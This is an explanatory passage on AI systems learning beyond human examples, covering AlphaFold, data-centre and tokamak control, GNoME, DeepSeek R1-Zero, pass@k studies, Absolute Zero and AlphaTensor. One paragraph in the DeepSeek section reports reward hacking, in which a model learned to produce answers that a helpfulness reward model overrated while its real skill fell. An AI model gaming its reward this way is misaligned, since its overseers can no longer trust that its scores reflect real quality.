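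## Protein folding, energy and materials: the applications DeepMind named

In 2017, Silver and Hassabis hoped that "similar techniques" to AlphaGo Zero's would help with protein folding, energy use and new materials. DeepMind went on to work on all three. It had its greatest success with proteins, for which Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But AlphaFold, the program behind the prize, learned from data that scientists had spent decades collecting, not by self-play.

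A protein is a chain built from 20 kinds of amino acids. It folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Biologists can read the sequence cheaply, but finding the shape takes months or years of laboratory work, so they wanted to predict it from the sequence. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023) reports Hassabis saying that DeepMind began its protein-folding project roughly the day its team returned from the match against Lee Sedol. The first AlphaFold beat all its competitors in 2018 but was too inaccurate for most laboratory uses, and DeepMind replaced it with a completely new design.

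### What AlphaFold 2 learned from

The main source of training data for AlphaFold was the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive of structures that laboratories have determined, mostly by X-ray crystallography. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) reported that around 100,000 unique proteins had known structures. They trained the network on structures released by the end of April 2018.

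The program also uses the sequences of related proteins from other organisms. Suppose a positively charged amino acid at position 20 touches a negatively charged one at position 85. If a mutation reverses the charge at position 20, the two will repel each other and the protein may no longer fold, unless position 85 changes too. So in organisms that survive, the two positions tend to change together. AlphaFold 2 uses such patterns as evidence that two positions touch, even when they are far apart in the chain. One of the databases it searches contains 2.2 billion sequences.

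Finally, AlphaFold 2 learned from its own predictions. An initial network predicted structures for about 356,000 proteins, and the researchers kept the predictions in which it was most confident. They then trained a new network from scratch, taking three quarters of its examples from these predictions and a quarter from the PDB.

This resembles self-play, but no game result shows whether a prediction was right. The method probably helps because the second network has to reach the same answer as the first from less information, such as only some of the related sequences. If the first network is confidently wrong about a protein, the second will learn the mistake unless training on the laboratory structures corrects it.

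### The knowledge its designers built in

AlphaFold 2's network keeps a table with an entry for each pair of amino acids, describing how the two are related in space. The entries have to be consistent with one another. For any three amino acids i, j and k, the distances must satisfy

d(i, j) ≤ d(i, k) + d(k, j).

The designers therefore made the network update each entry using the two others that complete a triangle with it. This makes consistent tables easier to learn, but does not enforce the triangle inequality. A second part of the network, the structure module, assigns each amino acid a position and an orientation. Its calculations give the same structure whichever way the whole protein is turned.

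The main training penalty also reflects geometry. It compares the predicted structure with the laboratory structure from the viewpoint of every amino acid and takes the average of

min(‖xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ − yᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾‖, c)

where xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the predicted position of atom i as seen from amino acid k, yᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is its measured position, and c is a cap that keeps a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating. A mirror image of a protein has all the right distances between atoms but is still wrong. This penalty detects the error because the atoms appear on the wrong side of each amino acid.

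The designers of AlphaFold 2 left out much of what biochemists know. For example, the network has no formula for scoring hydrogen bonds, but it learned to place them well. AlphaFold 2 uses a conventional physics model only to tidy up the finished structure, which does not make it more accurate. Most of the built-in knowledge is about geometry, not about which folds to expect, so it rules out few correct answers. Jumper and colleagues thought this knowledge let the network learn far more efficiently from the limited number of known structures.

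### The CASP14 result and the ablations

Every two years, the organisers of the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) give research groups the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have recently solved but not published. A common score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of amino acids placed correctly. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) gives the best median scores for the hardest category, proteins that do not detectably resemble any with a known structure.

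| Contest | Best program | Median GDT |
|---|---|---|
| CASP12, 2016 | best of the earlier methods | about 40 |
| CASP13, 2018 | AlphaFold | 58.9 |
| CASP14, 2020 | AlphaFold 2 | 87 |

AlphaFold 2's median score across all categories was 92.4. A score of 90 means that even the atomic details are mostly right. Leaving out the worst-fitting 5% of each protein, its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

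Jumper and colleagues removed components of the system and found that many mechanisms contributed to its accuracy. A network that used only one of their two ways of updating the table by triangles could still predict structures accurately, though using both worked better. The program was also accurate when trained only on laboratory structures and not on its own predictions.

The program depended heavily on related sequences. Its accuracy fell substantially when it had fewer than about 30 to compare, while having more than 100 helped little. Removing one large sequence database lowered the average GDT by 0.4 points and removing another lowered it by 0.7, but removing both lowered it by 6.1, because each could partly make up for the loss of the other. No ablation removed the laboratory structures, because without them the network would have had no answers to learn from.

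Researchers outside DeepMind later retrained the system on the same kinds of data. According to *OpenProteinSet* (2023), their version averaged 73.8 GDT on 90 targets from the next CASP, compared with 74.6 for the original. They used the original network to generate the predicted structures for training, so the replication was not completely independent.

### Measurements and opinions

A program that copies Go experts also copies the mistakes they share. The Protein Data Bank (PDB) records laboratory measurements, and a mistaken belief that biologists share about how proteins fold affects an X-ray measurement much less than it affects their guesses. Random measurement errors also tend to average out over many examples.

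The same distinction applies in medicine. A network trained to match radiologists' diagnoses will learn the errors they have in common, but one trained to predict biopsy results from the same scans can become more accurate than the radiologists. People collect the data in both cases, but their opinions determine the right answer only in the first.

AlphaFold 2 learned from protein structures that laboratories had measured, and it predicted structures from sequences more accurately than any expert could. It therefore refutes the loose idea that a system trained on data gathered by people can't do better than people. It is not a counterexample to the imitation-ceiling claim, which concerns copying experts.

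The way protein structures are measured brings other limits. Most structures in the PDB come from crystals, and Bouatta and colleagues think AlphaFold 2 may actually predict the shape a protein takes under conditions where it would crystallise. AlphaFold 2 scored below 70 GDT on five CASP14 targets. Laboratories had measured two of these by nuclear magnetic resonance, which does not require crystals, and the other three were parts of larger complexes.

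Some proteins switch between shapes. In *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, Schafer and Porter (2025) tested AlphaFold 2's ability to predict these shapes, using a version of the network trained on fewer structures. They traced some of AlphaFold 2's successes to its training set, so it may have memorised the alternative shapes instead of learning why proteins adopt them.

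A 2026 study, *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, found that predicted protein shapes could stay the same after sequence changes that should have disrupted them. In one test, the researchers changed a protein's sequence but left the related sequences alone, so AlphaFold 3 still had evidence for the original shape. Even so, if the program had learned the physics of folding, its predictions should have reflected the damage.

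### Removing built-in knowledge

AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described in 2024, also predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Rules written for amino acids do not fit all of these molecules, so the designers removed many of those rules. The new structure module starts with atoms in random positions and repeatedly corrects the positions until the atoms form a structure. This method, called diffusion, is also used in image generators.

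Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) report in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* that they removed AlphaFold 2's orientation for each amino acid, its built-in treatment of rotation, its penalties for chemically impossible structures, and most of its processing of related sequences. They had already noticed that simplifying AlphaFold 2's structure module made little difference to accuracy. They kept the table of pairs and its 48 layers of processing largely unchanged, and continued to train on the PDB. AlphaFold 3 predicted single proteins more accurately than AlphaFold 2, but it was still less accurate on proteins with few known relatives than on those with many.

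Some of the removed knowledge came back through the training data. AlphaFold 3 tended to wrongly predict neat structures for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. The designers corrected this by also training it on predictions from an earlier AlphaFold, in which such parts appear as long loose strands. AlphaFold 3 predicted RNA structures less accurately than the best CASP15 entry, which had help from human experts.

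*SimpleFold* (2025) describes a network that goes further, dropping the table of pairs and the triangle updates and using only standard transformer blocks. Its largest version, with three billion adjustable weights, was competitive on standard tests, and accuracy improved as the network grew. Both results are what the built-in-knowledge claim predicts. However, the training data included about nine million structures predicted by earlier programs, so SimpleFold may have learned indirectly from the geometry built into AlphaFold 2. A better test would be to train both designs at several sizes, using only laboratory structures.

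### Protein design by general-purpose models

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that these models, which are not specialised for biology, could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. For one target, the model first proposed how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote a program to explore suitable shapes and amino acids.

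OpenAI's laboratory partner, Onava, tested 322 small proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs, meant to attach to five human proteins. It found evidence of binding for 35 of the 322, or 10.9%. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) notes that each target had at least one success, but 18 of the 35 were for a single target.

GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes, and specialised models helped with other steps. SolubleMPNN chose amino acid sequences for the shapes, and Boltz-2 and ESMFold2 helped select which designs to test. In a separate experiment, GPT-6.2 wrote new sequences for existing structures. Of its designs for one target, 85% bound, as did 62% of those for another. This task is easier because the model starts from a shape already known to work.

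凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news article, compares the 10.9% hit rate with the 19% that the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported for 95 designs. OpenAI acknowledged the difference but noted that hit rates depend on how strictly researchers select designs before testing and on what they count as binding, so the two rates don't show which program designs better shapes. On MotifBench, a computer test of designing proteins around a given feature, OpenAI's latest internal model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

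The general models remain far behind specialised ones at AlphaFold's task, predicting a protein's complete structure from its sequence. The best internal model scored 0.38 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and ESMFold2 scored 0.93. So general training has produced skill in protein design, but it hasn't yet made specialised models unnecessary.

### Why self-play had no equivalent for proteins

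AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games because a computer can apply the rules of Go exactly and with very little computation. To learn about proteins in the same way, a program would need to propose a shape and quickly find out whether it was right. A protein usually settles into its lowest-energy state, so its shape could in principle be calculated from physics, but exact calculations are impossible on present computers. Bouatta and colleagues wrote in 2021 that even approximate simulations could fold only small proteins of 10 to 80 amino acids. AlphaFold 2 accurately predicted the structure of a protein with 2,180 amino acids.

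An approximate energy formula could serve as the reward, but a program trained to maximise it might find shapes that score well only because the formula is wrong. Laboratory experiments are far more reliable but much too slow. If each experiment took six months, doing one for every game in AlphaGo Zero's three-day training run would take about 2.5 million years of work.

A program also could not search every possible shape, because a chain of 100 amino acids that tried shapes at random would need about 10⁵² years to find the right one. Existing structures and evolutionary records greatly narrow the possibilities. In *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, Baek and colleagues (2021) observed that methods that learned from the PDB were already outperforming those that modelled the folding process. Bouatta and colleagues noted that DeepMind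 had not used reinforcement learning in any version of AlphaFold it had disclosed.

### Cooling and plasma control

DeepMind was already working on energy in 2016, when it reported that its recommendations had cut the energy Google used to cool a data centre by up to 40%. The recommendations came from neural networks that had learned from the centre's sensor records how different settings would affect energy use. In 2018, DeepMind let a similar system control the cooling directly, within limits set by human operators. Savings grew from about 12% to 30% over nine months as the system gathered more data.

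*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reported savings of 9% and 13% in trials at two other sites. The program also began with records from existing controllers, which gave it a safe starting point because a building is hard to simulate accurately and random settings could overheat it.

DeepMind's work on nuclear fusion came closer to AlphaGo Zero's method, although it concerns a possible source of energy rather than energy use. A tokamak uses magnets to hold extremely hot gas, or plasma, in place. In *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained a network by trial and error in a simulator, then used it on a real tokamak in Lausanne without further training. The network read 92 measurements and set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It produced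 several plasma shapes and held two separate plasmas at once.

Physicists could supply a good simulator, so the network did not need examples of people controlling a plasma. The physicists also wrote the rewards, which specified the plasma's desired shape, position and current. The simulator was less reliable under some conditions, so the researchers trained the network to avoid those conditions.

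### New materials

In materials science, computers can check whether a proposed crystal is stable, but only approximately. *Scaling Deep Learning for Materials Discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes GNoME, a DeepMind system that generates possible crystals and uses a neural network to pick those likely to be stable. The system then calculates their energies using a standard approximation to quantum mechanics and trains the network on the results. A crystal counts as stable if no mixture of other known materials with the same overall composition has lower energy.

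GNoME started from about 69,000 materials in a public database, and researchers designed the methods for generating candidates, such as swapping one element for a similar one. Over several rounds of learning, the share of its selected crystals that proved stable in the calculations rose from under 6% to over 80%. Like AlphaGo Zero, it improved by learning from results that a computer could generate. It found 2.2 million structures more stable than previously known alternatives. About 380,000 of them remained stable when also compared with one another.

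Cheetham and Seshadri, two materials chemists, examined GNoME's list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were close variants of known materials, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium. The calculations also give each atom a fixed place, but in many real crystals two elements share the same sites at random, so GNoME can list an ordered version of a known disordered material as new.

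A related dispute concerned A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that used DeepMind's stability data to help choose which compounds to make. Its developers reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the results in 2024 and concluded that none of the compounds was new, often because the laboratory had made a known disordered material.

Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the crystals GNoME predicted, so at least some of its predictions correspond to real materials. But GNoME learned to find crystals with low calculated energy, which does not guarantee that anyone can make them or will have a use for them. Chemists still have to find out which ones are worth making.

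## Language models that learn to reason without worked examples

A program can check a language model's answer to a contest mathematics problem exactly and almost instantly by comparing it with the correct one. Protein folding had no such check. A model can therefore learn to solve these problems by trial and error, much as AlphaGo Zero learned Go. Developers had usually shown models worked solutions to imitate before any reinforcement learning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained without this step.

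DeepSeek's reason for training without worked examples was a version of the human-start claim. Guo, Yang and colleagues argued in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025) that imitating human solutions may hinder a model's exploration, because people often leave out the reflection and checking that led to an answer. A textbook solution, for example, omits the failed attempts, so a model that copies it gets no practice in noticing when its own attempt is failing.

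### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion adjustable weights that had learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of web pages and e-books. DeepSeek then gave it problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic that a program could mark. The 26,000 mathematics questions ranged from regional contests to international olympiads. DeepSeek left out proofs because they are hard to check automatically. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for writing out its reasoning before its answer, but this reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

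For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and the training method compares them with one another. If answer i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58.

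| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reinforce | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 0 | none to discourage |

Training therefore reinforces a correct answer more strongly when few of the eight answers are correct. When all eight are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

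The method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In the simple learning rule described earlier, it uses the group's mean result to estimate V, the average result under the current policy. Older methods train a second network to estimate V, usually one about as large as the model. GRPO also penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, as AlphaStar's training did. But DeepSeek regularly replaced the reference with the latest version of the model, so the penalty slowed the model's changes without tying it permanently to its starting point.

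DeepSeek also tried the kind of tree search AlphaGo used, without success. A text can continue in far more ways than a chess game can, and Guo and colleagues found it hard to train a value network accurate enough to guide the search.

### Results, and the return of examples in R1

The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students. R1-Zero answered 77.9% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 37.8% for the human contestants and 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3, a model trained conventionally from the same base. AI systems have since solved open research problems, so these scores are now useful mainly for comparing training methods.

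As R1-Zero trained, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common in its answers. "Wait" was almost absent at first and increased sharply after about 8,000 training steps. Guo and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, was more doubtful. He told Science News, in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, that the training rewards every token of a successful answer, including detours and dead ends. The written reasoning may therefore help the model without showing how it reached its answer.

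R1-Zero's answers were also hard to read and often mixed Chinese and English, probably because the model's pretraining text was mostly in those two languages. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, R1, by training the base model to imitate worked examples before reinforcement learning began. To make the examples, the developers collected R1-Zero's solutions to thousands of problems and kept those that were correct and readable. People rewrote some in a conversational style, another model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results.

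Guo and colleagues describe the motive as "primarily product-driven", because users prefer reasoning they can follow. They suggest that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond "current human priors". People influenced how R1 presents its reasoning, but much of the problem-solving in the examples came from R1-Zero. Later stages added more reinforcement learning, about 600,000 reasoning examples that the developers selected from a model's correct answers, and about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation.

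| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| Chinese high school olympiad, 2024 | 88.1 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions about format) | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 24.7 | 87.6 |

The 2024 AIME had 30 questions in two papers, so the difference between the models is about half a question, which is too small to show that the examples limited R1's mathematics. R1 did worse on the Chinese olympiad and on graduate-level science, and much better at programming and at tasks without an exact answer. R1 also had more data and more stages of training, so the comparison is not a controlled test of the claim that starting from human examples limits a model.

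In an experiment with a smaller model, a reward for keeping to one language made the output more readable but slightly lowered programming scores. Mathematics scores stayed about the same.

For open-ended requests, DeepSeek used reward models, which are networks trained on ranked answers to predict which answer is more helpful. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at contest programming. The model had learned to produce answers that the reward model overrated, which is known as reward hacking. This differs from the limit described by the human-judge claim, but it is another reason why DeepSeek's method worked best where a program could check the answer.

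### What "zero" leaves in

The "zero" in R1-Zero refers to the absence of worked solutions between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The model had already learned from trillions of tokens of mostly human text, including a lot of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues say that this text enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning could then pick out the good ones.

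R1-Zero needed pretraining for much the same reason that VPT needed videos of human play in Minecraft. A model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a 15% chance of at least one success in a group of 16 attempts. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, the chance is about 1 in 62,500. A network with random weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would write a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts.

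Judging by cost, most of R1-Zero's training was pretraining. DeepSeek put the reinforcement learning at $202,000. The base model had cost about $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Reinforcement learning was therefore about 3% of the total cost, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned everything it knew about good play by trial and error.

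Some of the web pages in the pretraining text contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero might have learned its reasoning from them. To test this, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that another company released a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the conventionally trained version. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, another of the paper's reviewers, told Scientific American that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work also suggested that DeepSeek's method did not need examples from OpenAI.

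However, the method needed a capable base model. In DeepSeek's early trials, models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights made no meaningful progress on AIME. Their answers got longer but also more repetitive.

R1-Zero tests whether a model already trained on human text also needs worked solutions, and for contest mathematics it did not. Because the model started from human text, the result does not test the full human-start claim.

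### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

If the base model could already produce good solutions occasionally, reinforcement learning may only have made them more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

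1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. The table gives the average over the two problems.

| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6% | 55% | almost 100% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is far better if it has one attempt, but the base model solves more problems if it has many.

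Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on olympiad-level problems that it had not trained on.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems when given many attempts. A version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made models more reliable on problems they could already solve but did not extend the models' reasoning beyond the limits of the base model.

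The researchers checked whether the base model had reached its correct answers by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. For five of the six problems they could judge clearly, the base model had produced at least one sound solution. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing rarely produces a program that passes every test.

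The evidence that training narrows what a model can solve is weaker than the evidence that it adds little. After 150 steps, the loss in pass@256 was under one point, and some other reinforcement learning methods finished slightly above the base model. The loss grew with further training on the same 2,000 problems, so overtraining on a small set may explain part of it.

It is also debatable whether a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts has the ability to solve it. A user who cannot tell which attempt is correct gains little. Yue and colleagues accept that even random typing would produce every solution given an astronomically large number of attempts, so whether a solution is "already present" in a model is a matter of degree. AlphaGo Zero's untrained network could also have played a brilliant move by chance.

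Small gains can matter a lot in long problems. If a solution needs 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will succeed in 12% of attempts. The trained model can then solve a problem that the base model in practice cannot, even though the base model could already do each step some of the time. Pass@k would show this difference only on problems so long that the base model fails even with hundreds of attempts.

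Yue and colleagues explain their result by applying the reasoning behind the human-start claim to pretraining. They call the knowledge a model gains in pretraining a "double-edged sword" because it leads the model to answers that earn rewards but also limits which answers it tries. This explanation would be hard to test, because a model without pretraining would never receive a reward.

### Replies from other models and longer training

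Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. They applied the same simple training to ten base models, using about 8,000 mathematics problems for each. The trained version of Mistral-Small-24B, from the French company Mistral, stayed 13 to 30 percentage points ahead of the base model at every k up to 128. They concluded that the training had improved the model's reasoning and not merely reordered its most likely answers.

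Yue and colleagues drew much of their mathematical evidence from Qwen and Llama models that Zeng's team had trained, so the two teams' disagreement may come mainly from the choice of base model. The Qwen2.5 models had been pretrained on a lot of synthetic data and already checked their own work. Mistral-Small-24B almost never did so at first, but after training it checked its work or abandoned a failing approach in about half of its answers.

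The Mistral result is not conclusive either. A base model that had not caught up after 128 attempts might do so after 1,000. Base models also often keep generating text until they reach the length limit, so part of the gain may have come from learning to finish an answer.

Another reply is that the training was too short. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would give a model abilities its base model lacks. Researchers at Nvidia argued that it does, in work on a method called prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL). *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for a curriculum, in which the choice and order of training material change as the model learns.

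Training a weaker model to copy a stronger one, called distillation, extends what the weaker model can solve. Yue and colleagues found that a small Qwen model trained on R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts per problem they tested. Guo and colleagues compared distillation with reinforcement learning in a larger Qwen model with 32 billion weights. It scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning alone and 72.6% after imitating R1's solutions. The student stayed below R1's 79.8%, as the imitation-ceiling claim predicts, although it was also a much smaller model. Imitation worked better here because the student had a teacher well above its own level, which the strongest model in a field does not have.

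### Which examples help and which hurt

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, investigated what makes a base model a good starting point for reinforcement learning. They trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models began with similarly low scores, but after the same training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

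The researchers traced the difference to four habits: checking results, abandoning an approach that fails, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. Qwen already showed them, especially the first two, and Llama rarely did. The team then trained Llama briefly on examples of these habits, which the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written. After reinforcement learning, this version of Llama did as well as Qwen or better.

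In further experiments, examples with only wrong solutions worked as well as correct ones, provided they showed the same habits. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless placeholders left Llama at 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone were not enough. The team also produced the effect without Countdown examples, by further pretraining Llama on mathematical web pages selected for these habits.

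Examples before reinforcement learning can help, but Zeng and colleagues found that they can also hurt, which bears directly on the human-start claim. The researchers trained Mistral-Small-24B to imitate about 15,000 short, conventional worked solutions that went straight to the answer. They saved the model after 100 and 500 steps of imitation, then applied the same reinforcement learning to both versions and to the base model.

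The models first trained to imitate examples started well ahead of the base model, but it overtook them and finished with higher accuracy. The model given 500 steps of imitation training did worse than the one given 100. The imitation-trained models also learned to check their work and try alternatives less often. Training on examples unrelated to mathematics led to a similar conclusion.

This is close to the controlled comparison that the Go experiments lacked. The versions had the same network, pretraining and reinforcement learning, and differed only in how much they had imitated. Supporters of the human-start claim expect this result, and its likely cause is the one they describe. A model that has learned to write polished solutions seldom writes "let's try another possibility", so reinforcement learning has few successful examples of such exploration to reinforce.

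The evidence comes mainly from one model, and longer training might have closed the gap. Every version had also learned from human text in pretraining, so the experiment supports only the narrower claim that imitating conventional solutions can make a model worse at learning for itself. Together with the Countdown results, the experiment suggests that what examples contain matters more than whether a model sees any. Solutions that include mistakes and corrections widen the range of things a model tries. People write such solutions, but most of the ones they publish leave out the mistakes and corrections, which narrows that range.

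### Absolute Zero: a model that sets its own problems

R1-Zero still relied on people for its problems and for many of the correct answers. Some of the Tsinghua University researchers who had questioned what reinforcement learning adds later removed the need for both. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) worried that good human-written problems would become scarce, and that a system more capable than people might learn little from problems people write.

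In one method, a single model both sets and solves problems. Each problem consists of a short program, an input and the output that the program produces. The model writes the program and input, and a computer runs the program to get the output, rejecting programs that fail or give different results when run twice. The model then has to work out one of the three parts from the others: it may predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples. The computer checks the model's answer by running code, so no person has to supply the correct answer.

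The model also has to learn which problems are worth setting. It attempts each new problem several times, and if s is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for setting the problem is

1 − s, or 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails

The model's reward for setting a problem is the share of its attempts that fail, so a problem it solves in two of eight attempts gives a reward of 0.75, and one it solves in seven of eight gives 0.125. But a problem it never solves gives no reward, because it may be impossible. As the model improves, the reward for old problems falls, so it has to set harder ones, much as self-play gives a game program stronger opponents.

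The researchers gave the model one example to start from, a program that returns whatever it receives. After training, they tested it on mathematics and programming problems that people had written and that it had not practised. The version built on Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model specialised in code, averaged 50.4%, up from 40.2% before training. ORZ, the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected, averaged 48.6%.

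ORZ started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B, however. The table compares only models that started from that version.

| Training problems | Programming | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| 8,500 selected by people (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| 57,000 selected by people (ORZ) | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Set by the model itself | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

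When training started from the same model, the problems it set itself helped about as much as 8,500 human problems and less than 57,000. Llama-3.1-8B also improved more from problems selected by people than from problems it set itself. Practice with small programs still raised the first model's mathematics score by almost 11 points, but there is no evidence in these comparisons that human problems had been holding the models back.

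That could change as people run short of problems that are hard enough for the models, and the method helped larger models more. Among the Qwen coding models, the average score rose by 5.7 points for the model with 3 billion weights, 10.2 for the one with 7 billion and 13.2 for the one with 14 billion. But all of these models had already learned to program from code written by people before they set their first problem. David Silver has since objected to using human text as a starting point at all, and none of these experiments tried to do without it.

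## Mathematics: results beyond what people had found

In parts of mathematics, programs have succeeded without using human text. Mathematics is also a good place to look for results beyond human knowledge, because a proof can be checked regardless of who or what found it. A correct solution to an open problem is new, unlike the answers to the contest problems in the previous section, which people already knew.

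Computers now do much of the work of checking proofs. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes out every step of a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before. A reinforcement learning system can use the result of this check as its reward, much as AlphaGo Zero used the result of a game.

### AlphaTensor: matrix multiplication as a game

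DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) applied AlphaZero's method to multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), one of the most common calculations in computing. The usual way of multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, because each of the 16 numbers in the answer is a sum of four products. Adding before multiplying can reduce the number of multiplications. For example, ac + ad + bc + bd takes four multiplications, but (a + b)(c + d) gives the same result with one.

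In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 grid of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

AlphaTensor looks for such methods by playing a single-player game, which *Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears* (2023) describes. The game starts with a three-dimensional table that records which products contribute to which numbers in the answer. For 4 × 4 matrices, the table has 16 × 16 × 16 cells, 64 of them containing a 1 and the rest 0. On each move, the program chooses three lists of 16 numbers, u, v and w, and changes every cell S(i, j, k) to

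S(i, j, k) − uᵢ vⱼ wₖ

Each move represents one multiplication. The lists u and v determine which entries of the two matrices to combine before multiplying, and w determines where the product goes in the answer. If the program reduces the table to zeros in 47 moves, it has found a correct method with 47 multiplications. The program loses a point for every move, so it learns to finish in fewer moves.

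Random play would almost never clear the table. If each number in the lists is a whole number from −2 to 2, there are 5⁴⁸ possible moves, or more than 10³³. DeepMind addressed this by generating examples backwards. A computer chooses some random moves and adds up what they would remove, which gives a starting table with a known solution. AlphaTensor's network learned from these examples as well as from its own games. Sun and Li (2024) reproduced the system in *OpenTensor* and found that reducing a bias in the generated examples made training faster.

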